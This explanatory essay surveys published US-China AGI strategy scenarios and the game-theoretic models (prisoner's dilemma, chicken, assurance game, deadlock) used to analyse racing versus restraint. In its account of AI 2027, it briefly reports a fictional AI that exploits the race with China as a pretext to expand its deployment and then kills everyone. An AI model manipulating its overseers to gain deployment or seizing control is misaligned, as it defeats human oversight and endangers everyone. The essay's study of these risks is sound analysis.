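# Published scenarios of great-power strategy on the path to AGI and the games they assume

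## The scenarios and the games used to read them

Published scenarios of great-power AI strategy are detailed accounts of how governments, chiefly those of the United States and China, might act as AI approaches and then surpasses human ability. Researchers, campaigners and think tanks have written a growing number of them since 2024. Most are organised around two thresholds. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best people at nearly all cognitive work. The main question is whether states race towards superintelligence or hold back.

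The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group that has written two of the best-known scenarios, defends scenario writing in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. The group argues that many proposals for handling AGI no longer seem workable once somebody tries to write a plausible sequence of events in which they help. For example, a politician can say "Beat China to AGI" without explaining what follows, but a scenario writer has to decide what the winner does in the year before the loser catches up. The group tests each step by asking what happens next, and whether every actor is already doing what serves it best given what the others are doing. It also concedes that stories mislead. A story follows a single path without marking which steps its writers consider likely, and people tend to rate an event as likelier once they can picture it.

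### Kinds of scenario

The main documents, in order of publication:

- June 2024: *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, argues that the United States and its allies must reach superintelligence first.
- October 2024: *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), lessons from a simulation game about AI races between companies and states.
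- March 2025: *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state of affairs in which rivals answer any bid for AI dominance with sabotage.
- April 2025: AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a dated story that splits in late 2027 into a "race" ending, which reaches superintelligence that December, and a "slowdown" ending.
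- November 2025: *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary.
- June 2026: GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, five futures from the British government's science office.
- July 2026: AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a plan told as a story, in which Washington and Beijing delay superintelligence by ten years.

*AI 2027* is a forecast. Its writers say they aimed for predictive accuracy and were not recommending anything. One of them, Eli Lifland, said on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted the most plausible story compatible with a great deal of detail. On the large points, such as the date and the degree of government involvement, they chose roughly what they thought most likely. They then added details they knew were improbable. Lifland recalled giving the exact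 goals of the story's AI a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%. They also couldn't just pick the most likely event at every step, because the story would then never include an upheaval with a 3% chance each month, even though it would more likely than not occur within two years.

By contrast, the group calls *AI 2040* "a recommendation, not a prediction". Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised its message: people cannot stave off superintelligence, but they can slow it until the world is ready. An agreement that holds for a decade in a recommendation is not evidence that it would hold in reality, so a reader has to check whether either government would gain by breaking it. Drafting a recommendation can still expose gaps. While planning a pause between the United States and China, the AI Futures Project noticed that much of the technology for checking compliance did not yet exist, and went back and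 added a crash programme to develop it. The draft treaty of November 2025 is also a recommendation, in legal form.

According to chapter summaries published by Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), *Situational Awareness* argues that superintelligence will bring a decisive economic and military advantage, then predicts some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The prediction illustrates the argument but adds no support to it. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that Aschenbrenner's case for imminent AGI depends on assumptions that need closer scrutiny.

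Some reports describe several possible futures instead of predicting one. GO-Science combined six critical uncertainties in different ways to produce five narratives, and left out any action by the British government so that officials could test policies against the narratives. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, chose the futures in *The future of AI* for diversity as well as plausibility. They range from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, the very fast progress that results when AI does the research that improves AI.

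In exercises with human players, the players take the parts of governments and companies and choose their moves. The AI Futures Project values these exercises because each player pursues the goals of an assigned role, so the story rarely depends on somebody overlooking an obvious advantage. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 such exercises. The exercises are evidence of how the players think leaders would behave, which may differ from how leaders do behave.

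### Payoffs, best replies and equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Its simplest model has two players with two moves each. In the contest over superintelligence the players are states, and each either races, pushing towards superintelligence as fast as possible, or restrains. That makes four outcomes. A payoff is a number for how much a state wants an outcome, and four letters stand for one state's payoffs:

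| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | R | S |
| **State races** | T | P |

R is the reward for mutual restraint, T the temptation to race alone, S the "sucker's payoff" for restraining alone, and P the punishment for a mutual race. The rival has its own table, with the same ordering in the simplest games.

A best reply is the move that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. A player finds it by comparing the two payoffs within a column, R with T if the rival restrains and S with P if the rival races. An equilibrium is a pair of moves that are best replies to each other, so neither player gains by switching alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium,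 even though one friend would have preferred the other shop. The theory does not predict which meeting will happen.

### Four games

The order in which a state ranks the four payoffs decides which game it is in. Leaving aside equilibria in which players choose at random, the four games that matter most for the scenarios are these:

| Game | Ordering | Best reply to restraint | Best reply to racing | Equilibrium |
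|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Race | Race | Both race |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Race | Restrain | One races, the other gives way |
| Assurance game | R > T > P > S | Restrain | Race | Both restrain, or both race |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Race | Race | Both race |

The prisoner's dilemma dates from work in the 1950s at RAND, the American policy research organisation, and RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) retells it. Police hold two partners in crime separately and offer each a lighter sentence for betraying the other. Each does better by talking, whatever the partner does, so both talk, and both end up worse off than if they had kept silent. Promises to keep silent are useless because whoever makes one gains by breaking it. The policy that follows is enforcement through inspections, backed by penalties heavy enough to push T,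 the payoff for betraying a partner who cooperates, below R, the payoff when both cooperate. Where that works, the states are in an assurance game instead.

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. A crash is the worst result for both, so a driver who is sure that the other will not swerve does best to swerve. A driver who commits to going straight, for example by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, therefore wins, provided that the other has seen it and has not done the same. Brinkmanship between states follows the same logic, and its danger is that both sides commit at once.

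The assurance game is also called the stag hunt or the trust dilemma. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases a hare gets nothing. Neither wants to cheat a reliable partner, so each needs reassurance that the other will cooperate. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, distinguish two ways of providing it. A commitment device changes the payoffs, for example by penalizing a broken promise. Verification, the means by which each side checks that the other keeps an agreement, makes cheating visible without changing the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any commitment between states could outweigh a question of survival, so they rely on verification, which they think need not be perfect.

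In their illustration, R is 10, T is 2, P is 1 and S is 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival restrains, restraint is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better whenever *p* exceeds one in nine. This threshold is low largely because R is much larger than T. As the gap between them shrinks towards zero, the threshold rises towards one.

Deadlock resembles a failed swap between two children who each have one sticker and like their own better than the other's. Each would love to have both stickers, but an honest exchange would leave both children less happy than no exchange. Neither inspectors nor goodwill would produce a deal. Negotiation could begin only if one side's wants changed, or its beliefs about the consequences.

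### Reading a game out of a story

Mutual racing is an equilibrium in three of these four games, so the fact that two states race in a scenario does not settle which game they are playing. Brief descriptions of a danger settle little either. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, had a language model match 604 AI risks that involve several actors to six standard games, and each risk fitted three games on average. They had asked for every plausible match, which pushes that number up. When they turned the risks into detailed stories and kept only those that fitted one game clearly, two human readers agreed on the game in 26 of 30 cases. Detail about consequences is what separates the games, and five questions bring it out:

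- What does winning alone bring?
- What does losing cost?
- How dangerous is racing?
- What is mutual restraint worth?
- What can each side see?

Winning the race alone is worth most if it gives the winner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose terms on every rival. Katzke and Futerman argue that this would require a leap in military power that was too sudden for rivals to match and that undermined their nuclear deterrents. Whether such a leap could happen is disputed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and others who expect espionage to erase any lead. The details to look for in a scenario are how long the lead lasts and what the leader achieves with it.

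A government may risk extinction to avoid losing the race to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. A government that regards subjection to China as no better than extinction will build, because 10% is less than 20%. If the loser keeps its independence and shares in the benefits, as Roussel and colleagues allow, the payoff from losing (S) rises and the government may choose not to build.

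Rendall and colleagues name three dangers of racing: that the rival wins, that the race sets off a war, and that people lose control of the AI. These dangers affect different payoffs. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' wishes in ways people can no longer stop. It would ruin a state whether it raced alone or against a rival, so it lowers both T and P, and a large enough risk turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. It lowers S too, because a runaway AI would also harm a country that had held back. A danger that arises only when both sides race lowers P alone, and if P falls below S, the game becomes chicken.

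Mutual restraint has drawbacks, such as delaying new medicines and economic growth. A state that minds these more than the dangers of a race is in deadlock, meaning it prefers a race to mutual restraint. The value of restraint also depends on whether it lasts. If one party can run a covert project (AI development hidden from the other parties to an agreement), then another party that signs is gambling between R, the payoff from mutual restraint, and S, the payoff from holding back while the other races.

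The game also depends on what each side can see. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may also expose military secrets. Roussel and colleagues add that states act on the dangers they perceive, which may differ from the real ones. Two governments facing the same facts can therefore be in different games. In one case Roussel and colleagues model, the leading state fears catastrophe and pauses, while the state behind sees a small chance to overtake and races.

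An author may also name one game while the events or premises imply another. Katzke and Futerman say this of advocates of a race, who assume that superintelligence could overpower a nuclear-armed state. A machine that strong would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and trying to build it would give rivals a reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the advocates' own premises describe an assurance game. This conclusion holds only if those dangers are likely enough to make a state prefer mutual restraint to winning alone, and they decline to estimate the likelihood of losing control. RAND's own publications show how much depends on including such dangers. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, names its game in the title, while *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root,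 2026) found that adding shared risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

Characters can also be wrong about the game they are in. In *AI 2027*, the White House believes by August 2027 that it must keep developing stronger AI or "catastrophically lose to China", and it turns away Chinese overtures about arms control. These beliefs explain its moves but don't match the actual payoffs. In the race ending, the AI that the officials rush to deploy kills everyone, so both countries would have done better if both had shown restraint. The officials' mistake helps the AI, which, in the AI Futures Project's summary, keeps using the race with China as an excuse to get itself deployed more widely.

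## What makes the same race one game or another

Whether a race towards superintelligence is a prisoner's dilemma, chicken, an assurance game or deadlock depends on the risk of catastrophe, its severity, the value of winning and the value of mutual restraint. Papers that seem to disagree about the nature of the race often share most of their assumptions and differ on one of these. A small model helps to find which one. Its round numbers are illustrative and are not estimates of the real odds.

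### A worked model

Two states each race or restrain. Winning alone is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. If both restrain, each gets V. A state that races alone wins unless a catastrophe happens, such as loss of control of the AI, which costs both states C. The probability of catastrophe is r if one state races and p if both do. (In the stag hunt example *p* stood for the chance that a rival restrains. Here it is a risk.) If both race and avoid catastrophe, each wins half the time. The four payoffs are then:

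- R = V
- T = 1 − r − rC
- S = −rC
- P = (1 − p)/2 − pC

Setting C at 1 makes a catastrophe as far below losing as losing is below winning. Setting V at 0.5 makes mutual restraint as good as an even chance of winning or losing safely. With C at 1 throughout, changes in the other three numbers produce all four games:

| V | r | p | R | T | S | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
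| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.25 | Chicken |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.1 | Assurance game |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.2 | Deadlock |

The prisoner's dilemma and chicken differ only in p. Racing alone is equally tempting in both, but in chicken a race between both states is so dangerous that a state does better to let its rival win. In the assurance game, racing is risky enough that even a guaranteed lead is worth less than mutual restraint. Deadlock has the same risks as the prisoner's dilemma, but the states value restraint less.

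Racing alone beats mutual restraint when T is greater than R, that is, when 1 − r(1 + C) is greater than V. Rearranging gives

r < (1 − V)/(1 + C).

With V at 0.5 and C at 1, the threshold is 25%. If C rises to 9, it drops to 5%. The threshold is the gap between the payoffs from winning and mutual restraint, divided by the gap between the payoffs from winning and catastrophe. The payoff from losing is not in the formula, so a government's dread of losing cannot by itself make it worthwhile to race against a restrained rival. That dread matters when the government doubts that the rival will show restraint.

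If the rival is racing, a state does better by joining when P > S, or (1 − p)/2 > (p − r)C. The left side is the chance of winning safely, and the right side is the expected harm from the danger that a second racer adds. With r = 0.1 and C = 1, the state should join if p is below 0.4.

Deadlock requires P to be greater than R, which means p < (1 − 2V)/(1 + 2C). No probability satisfies this once V reaches 0.5, because a race that each side wins half the time is worth at most 0.5.

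A fifth game, which game theorists call harmony, is also possible. For example, when V is 0.5, C is 1, r is 0.3 and p is 0.6, T is 0.4, S is −0.3 and P is −0.4. Restraint is then each government's best reply whatever the other does, so both would hold back without a treaty.

### How tempting it is to race alone

The RAND report by Abraham and colleagues has "prisoner's dilemma" in its title, but its model contains two games. Two countries choose between a baseline pace of AGI development and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. The first mover receives A and the other country receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either country costs both of them c, which covers uncontrolled AI, misuse and war between great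 powers. Accelerating is the best reply to both moves when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The first bracket is the improvement in a country's chance of coming first, and the second is how much better first place is than second. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, which makes the left side 2. If c is 1, T is 7, R is 6, P is 5 and S is 3, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 3, R is still 6, but T falls to 5, P to 3 and S to 1, which is an assurance game. Abraham and colleagues do not estimate c, so the paper's title describes one of two possibilities.

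The baseline strategy also falls short of a halt, because AGI still arrives and one country still gets it first. The countries choose only how carefully to proceed, so the model fits a dispute about safety standards better than a proposal to forgo superintelligence.

In a second version, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives and earn returns from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium if the careful pace yields sufficiently higher returns than the accelerated pace before AGI arrives, and the required difference grows as AGI gets closer. In the example with c at 1, a country that races alone gains 1 when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, the careful pace must earn about 0.11 more per round to offset that gain. If the chance is 50%, it must earn 1 more. An agreement that holds while AGI is distant could therefore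 break down as AGI approaches. If the accelerated pace yields higher returns before AGI, those returns discourage restraint from the start.

The countries might also agree that if either accelerates, both will accelerate permanently. If AGI is unlikely enough to arrive in any one round, this threat sustains restraint as long as the countries do better per round when both hold back than when both race. But the threat doesn't deter cheating that would go undetected until AGI arrives.

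*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, calculates how large the risk of losing control must be for mutual restraint to beat racing alone. It assigns a value of zero to nobody building superintelligence and makes losing as bad as winning is good. It also assumes the chance of losing control is the same whether one side builds or both do. If the resulting catastrophe is *k* times as bad as winning is good, racing alone is better only while that chance is below 1/(1 + *k*). The threshold is 10% for a catastrophe nine times as bad and 1% for one 99 times as bad. The worked model gives the same results with V at 0.5 and p equal to r.

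The essay was a reply to Hunter Ash, a critic of AI treaties, who argued that deterrence fails unless "your P(doom) is well north of 50%". Ash reasoned that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but building a superintelligence and using it are the same act, so a country that holds back has nothing to retaliate with. The essay answers that the 50% threshold follows only if a catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good. It notes that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk of AI takeover at 10% or more. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) similarly argues that even a selfish racer does not clearly benefit from going fast.

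This reply does not answer Ash's other worry, that a rival might build in secret. That worry concerns S, the payoff from holding back while the other side races, and the essay concedes that verification and assurance are the hard part. A commenter argued that for an individual leader, superintelligence soon could mean living more or less forever instead of dying of old age, which would make winning far more valuable. The essay's author replied that government decision-makers do not yet think this way. If they started to, the risk needed to deter them would rise.

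Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad a catastrophe must be, holding the risk fixed. In their model a state that wins after racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a state that pauses first causes none. Pausing does not end the contest, since one of the states still wins eventually, but it gives up speed. Take two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with uncertainty about the technology at the lower of the two levels they plot. A state that races against a pausing rival wins about 82% of the time. Their formulas then give these results, where the cost of catastrophe is a multiple of the value of a safe win:

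- Below about 1.6, both states race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, as in an assurance game.
- Above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

Cutting the winner's advantage by 30% lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the technological uncertainty lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because extra speed then has less effect on who wins.

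When one state is ahead, the two states can have different best choices. Suppose that one state would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. The leader pauses regardless of what its rival does once the cost passes about 1.4, while the laggard keeps racing against a pausing leader until the cost reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the only equilibrium is for the leader to pause and the laggard to race, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". A symmetric two-by-two game cannot have this as its only equilibrium. Their result suggests that a large American lead might make Washington more willing to pause without making Beijing any more willing.

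The 15% figure is the weakest part of the model. Roussel and colleagues derive it from surveys of AI researchers about bad outcomes in general, but the relevant figure is the extra risk from racing instead of pausing. If a carefully built superintelligence would also be dangerous, part of the 15% remains after a pause and the thresholds rise.

They also argue that governments increasingly see the cost as high, citing open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration by 28 countries and the founding of AI safety institutes. This evidence is mixed. The White House called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and a government can fund a safety institute and still believe that it must win the race.

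### Whether a second racer adds danger

RAND's model never produces chicken because it assumes the shared cost c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. If the rival is already accelerating, a country that joins in adds no danger and improves its own chances, so P is always greater than S. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a higher risk from two racers would change the game. If a second racer adds a further cost of 3 in the example with c at 1, P falls from 5 to 2, below S at 3, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes chicken.

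*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) examines the same assumption. Recursive self-improvement means an AI system designing a better one, which designs a better one still. Each side that starts the process gains 1, and each process causes expected damage of r to each side. Here r is an amount of damage, so it can exceed 1. If the damage from two processes adds up, both sides prefer a race when r is below 1/2, face a prisoner's dilemma when it is between 1/2 and 1, and do best to hold back when it is above 1. If two processes are no more dangerous than one, there is no prisoner's dilemma. Both sides then prefer a race when r is below 1 and face an assurance game when it is above 1.

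Conitzer illustrates this last case with two tenants of a duplex that may be so flammable that a candle in either apartment would burn down the whole house. Both like candles, but neither would light one if living there alone. If the neighbour's candles are already burning, though, a tenant gains no safety by blowing out their own, so both lighting candles is an equilibrium. Conitzer thinks tenants could reach this equilibrium out of habit, if they had always lit tiny, harmless candles and the shops then began to sell only large ones. AI developers have similarly grown used to everyone pushing ahead with weaker systems.

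Conitzer suspects that the truth lies between the two extremes. If a second process adds half as much damage as the first, the game is a prisoner's dilemma from 2/3 to 1 and an assurance game from 1 to 2, and above 2 restraint is best for each side. How much damage the second process adds depends on whether the two countries' AI systems would fail for the same reason. A second attempt adds little risk if all superintelligences built with current methods are uncontrollable, but a lot if each has a separate chance of going wrong.

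Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion than RAND. Two states are close to AGI, and each must decide whether to deploy first or let the other do so. A failed deployment ruins both, whichever state deployed. Suppose that a state loses 1 by deploying and has a 50% chance of success. If it succeeds, it gains 10, and if it fails, both states lose 100. The state that deploys expects 5 − 50 − 1 = −46, and the state that waits for its rival to deploy expects −50, so deploying is better by 4. If both states would lose 1,000 from a failure instead, the numbers are −496 and −500, and the gap is still 4. A larger catastrophe doesn't deter either state, because it adds the same expected loss whichever one deploys. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which states deploy despite expecting a loss.

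The difference from RAND comes from what each paper assumes the rival would otherwise do. Abraham and colleagues let both countries hold back from the start, so a large shared cost makes R better than T. Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given and compares only the payoffs from joining and not joining. In the worked model, this means comparing P with S when p equals r, and C cancels there too. The argument therefore applies to the end of a race that nobody stopped, and it doesn't show that states will start one. It is also weaker if a second racer adds danger, because part of the cost then no longer cancels. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a similar trap for companies, which race if the market is large enough, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

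### What mutual restraint is worth

The RAND report, the August 2026 essay and the evenly matched case in Roussel and colleagues all set the payoff for mutual restraint exactly halfway between those for winning and losing. This rules out deadlock, because waiting then leaves neither side worse off. The essay acknowledges in a note that if losing is less bad than winning is good, both sides prefer a race when the risk is very low.

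Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, put more weight on the value of restraint. They start from the game that advocates of racing have in mind and alter one payoff at a time:

| Stage of the argument | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Mutual racing is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
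| Winning brings less | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | On the border of an assurance game |
| Cooperation brings more | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Assurance game |

Only the order of the numbers matters. P falls because a race would worsen several separate dangers, including preventive war, misuse of AI that obeys its owners, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Solving alignment, the problem of making AI act as its developers intend, would not remove these dangers. Advocates of racing reply that alignment researchers need more advanced AI to study and to help with their work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if a race doubles the pace of progress, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before the next arrives. Much safety research also consists of tests for danger, which are of little use if the race keeps a developer from stopping.

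T falls because winning may not bring a decisive strategic advantage. AI that could overwhelm today's militaries might not overwhelm a rival only a few months behind, and a rival can narrow the gap by stealing the leader's model or sabotaging its data centres. An intelligence explosion could produce a larger lead, but it would also make the winner more likely to lose control of its AI.

The table understates some of these arguments and relies heavily on its last step. Making mutual racing worse leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma, as the second row shows. The same dangers would arise if only one side raced, so they should lower T and S as well. Raising R from 3 to 5 in the last step produces the assurance game, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum justify this increase by the benefits of joint safety rules, shared research and verified agreements.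 But these benefits come from a working agreement, and two states that merely refrain from racing would not get all of them.

An advocate of racing could instead argue for a lower R, even one low enough to make the game a deadlock, by stressing the benefits of early AGI that restraint would postpone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves list slower ageing and better decision-making among these benefits.

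Which game a race is also depends on the period over which a government adds up its payoffs. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used a repeated game with single-round payoffs of T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. Each round is deadlock, since two players who develop unsafely earn more than two careful ones. Unsafe play also builds up a risk of losing everything at the end. Over the whole game, two careful players expect 59 each, while two unsafe players expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster, so both do better by being careful if the risk of disaster exceeds about 13%. A government that counts only this year's gains could therefore see deadlock where one that counts the whole race sees a dilemma.

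Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race. They consider such certainty unrealistic, partly because a state's own choice affects its rival's. A government that starts racing may persuade the other side that restraint is hopeless. In July 2025 they did not think a race to AGI was under way, and they warned that advocating one could start it.

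### When the two sides believe different things

In the models so far, both players face the same risks and agree on what they are. Abraham and colleagues list differing perceptions among the limits of their work, and Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs about the cost of catastrophe to later research. We can use the worked model to see roughly what would change if the players' beliefs differed, keeping V at 0.5 and C at 1 and assuming each government knows what the other believes.

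Suppose a cautious government believes r is 0.3 and p is 0.4, which puts it in an assurance game, while a confident one believes they are 0.1 and 0.2, which puts it in a prisoner's dilemma. The confident government races whatever the other does. The cautious one prefers mutual restraint, but its best reply to racing is to race, so it expects a payoff of −0.1 instead of the 0.5 it would expect from mutual restraint. One confident government is therefore enough to start a race, and the cautious one cannot prevent it with promises. To prevent it, the confident government would have to change its mind about the risk or face a penalty for racing.

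If the cautious government instead believes that r is 0.1 and p is 0.5, it is playing chicken and gives way. The confident government then expects a payoff of 0.8. Governments therefore have a reason to appear less worried than they are, which makes their public statements about AI risk harder to interpret.

If one government has the preferences of an assurance game and its rival has those of chicken, no pair of moves is stable. The first wants to copy its rival and the second wants to do the opposite, so one of them would always rather switch. This can happen even when both governments take catastrophe seriously, if one mainly fears any race and the other mainly fears a contested one.

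Governments can also disagree about whose AI is dangerous. Suppose each government thinks its own superintelligence would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's a 50% chance. If both race and are equally likely to win, the overall risk is 30%. If both governments applied that 30% to every project, they would be in an assurance game, with T at 0.4 and R at 0.5. But each government uses its own 10% when it considers racing alone, so T rises to 0.8, and it uses the rival's 50% when it considers holding back, so S falls to −0.5. With P at 0.15, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and both governments can race because they think superintelligence is very dangerous, especially in the rival's hands.

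Tan calls the extra incentive the "saviour premium" and finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of AI companies. The premium equals the harm from a catastrophe, C, multiplied by the difference between a state's estimate of its own chance of success and its estimate of its rival's. If C is 100 and the difference is ten percentage points, the premium adds 10 to the value of deploying first. Tan concludes that the actors most afraid of catastrophe have the strongest incentive to race if they trust their own safety work more than their rival's. This holds when the rival will otherwise deploy. When the rival would restrain itself, a government that puts its own risk at 10% prefers mutual restraint once C exceeds 4, regardless of how it rates the rival's safety work.

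## The case for a United States national AGI project

In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the American government would and should take charge of building superintelligence. His argument starts with a forecast about technology and ends with a plan for dealing with China, and each step depends on the ones before it.

### From fast progress to a government project

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He expected AI to begin widely automating software engineering and other office work by 2027 or 2028. It would then take over AI research and set off an intelligence explosion, in which a hundred million artificial researchers would make ten years' progress in one. He expected superintelligence by 2030.

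He expects superintelligence to transform military power. *IIId. The Free World Must Prevail* uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead of 20 to 30 years can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in, yet the American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost 3,000 or more. If superintelligence compressed a century of military invention into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. In a very fast intelligence explosion, a few months might be enough.

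But unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner replies that better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could disable them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. This is the boldest step in the argument, because the attack would have to be almost perfect. Katzke and Futerman point out that the United States would not risk losing even one major city to win a war with China.

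The case also depends on China being a serious rival, because otherwise there would be no need to hurry. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought China was well behind but could "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms". Chinese firms could already make 7-nanometre chips, which he estimated were only two to three times worse value than Nvidia's equivalents. Electricity would be a bigger constraint than chips on the largest data centres, and China had added roughly as much generating capacity in ten years as the United States has in total. Better algorithms might give American companies the equivalent of ten or even a hundred times more computing power, but only if China could not steal them.

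Leopold Aschenbrenner thought stealing the American labs' secrets would be trivial. If a spy took the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of an AI that could do AI research, China would not need to build AGI itself. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a year-long study of how to set up and secure a national project, agrees that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American lab.

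In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner concludes that only the government could protect AGI research, by vetting and monitoring researchers and guarding data centres. He also wants the government in charge because a chief executive who alone commanded a superintelligence might be able to overthrow it, and because competing companies would struggle to slow down together when safety required it. He thinks a joint venture or defence contracts, like those with Boeing, are more likely than outright nationalisation. In his scenario, the leading labs would merge, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars.

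The project would exist to build and use a lead. A two-year lead would let it pause for six months during the intelligence explosion to make sure that its AI was under control, while a two-month lead would not. Once an American victory was clear, Washington would offer China noninterference in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting nonproliferation and safety rules.

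Aschenbrenner considers an earlier treaty "fanciful". Arms control in the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of nuclear weapons, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. A ban on superintelligence would be more like total nuclear disarmament, where the first state to cheat could dominate the rest.

### What Washington has done

Five months after the essay appeared, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, urged it to set up and fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first of ten key recommendations in the commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 members approved. The commission wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon to give AI suppliers a "DX rating", which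 puts an order ahead of others in a supplier's queue.

The Commission defined AGI as AI that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence. Neither of the measures it listed dealt with safety, spying or what to do with a lead. It therefore endorsed Aschenbrenner's race without the precautions he thought a government project would make possible.

Officials have since adopted the Manhattan Project's name more than the plan for a national AGI project. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). That November President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an order calling for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (Federal Register, 2025). But the mission aims to double scientific productivity within a decade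 using AI, according to Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. The budget reported by Washenko (2026) in *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* is far below the trillions that Aschenbrenner expected. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (Department of Energy, 2026) reports 297 projects in the first year, though the awards are for science despite the title.

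Congress has taken a smaller step towards planning for AGI. It required the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by April 2026, and the committee must report to Congress by the end of January 2027, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws. LawAI, a legal research group, notes that the committee's work includes policy on the risks of AGI.

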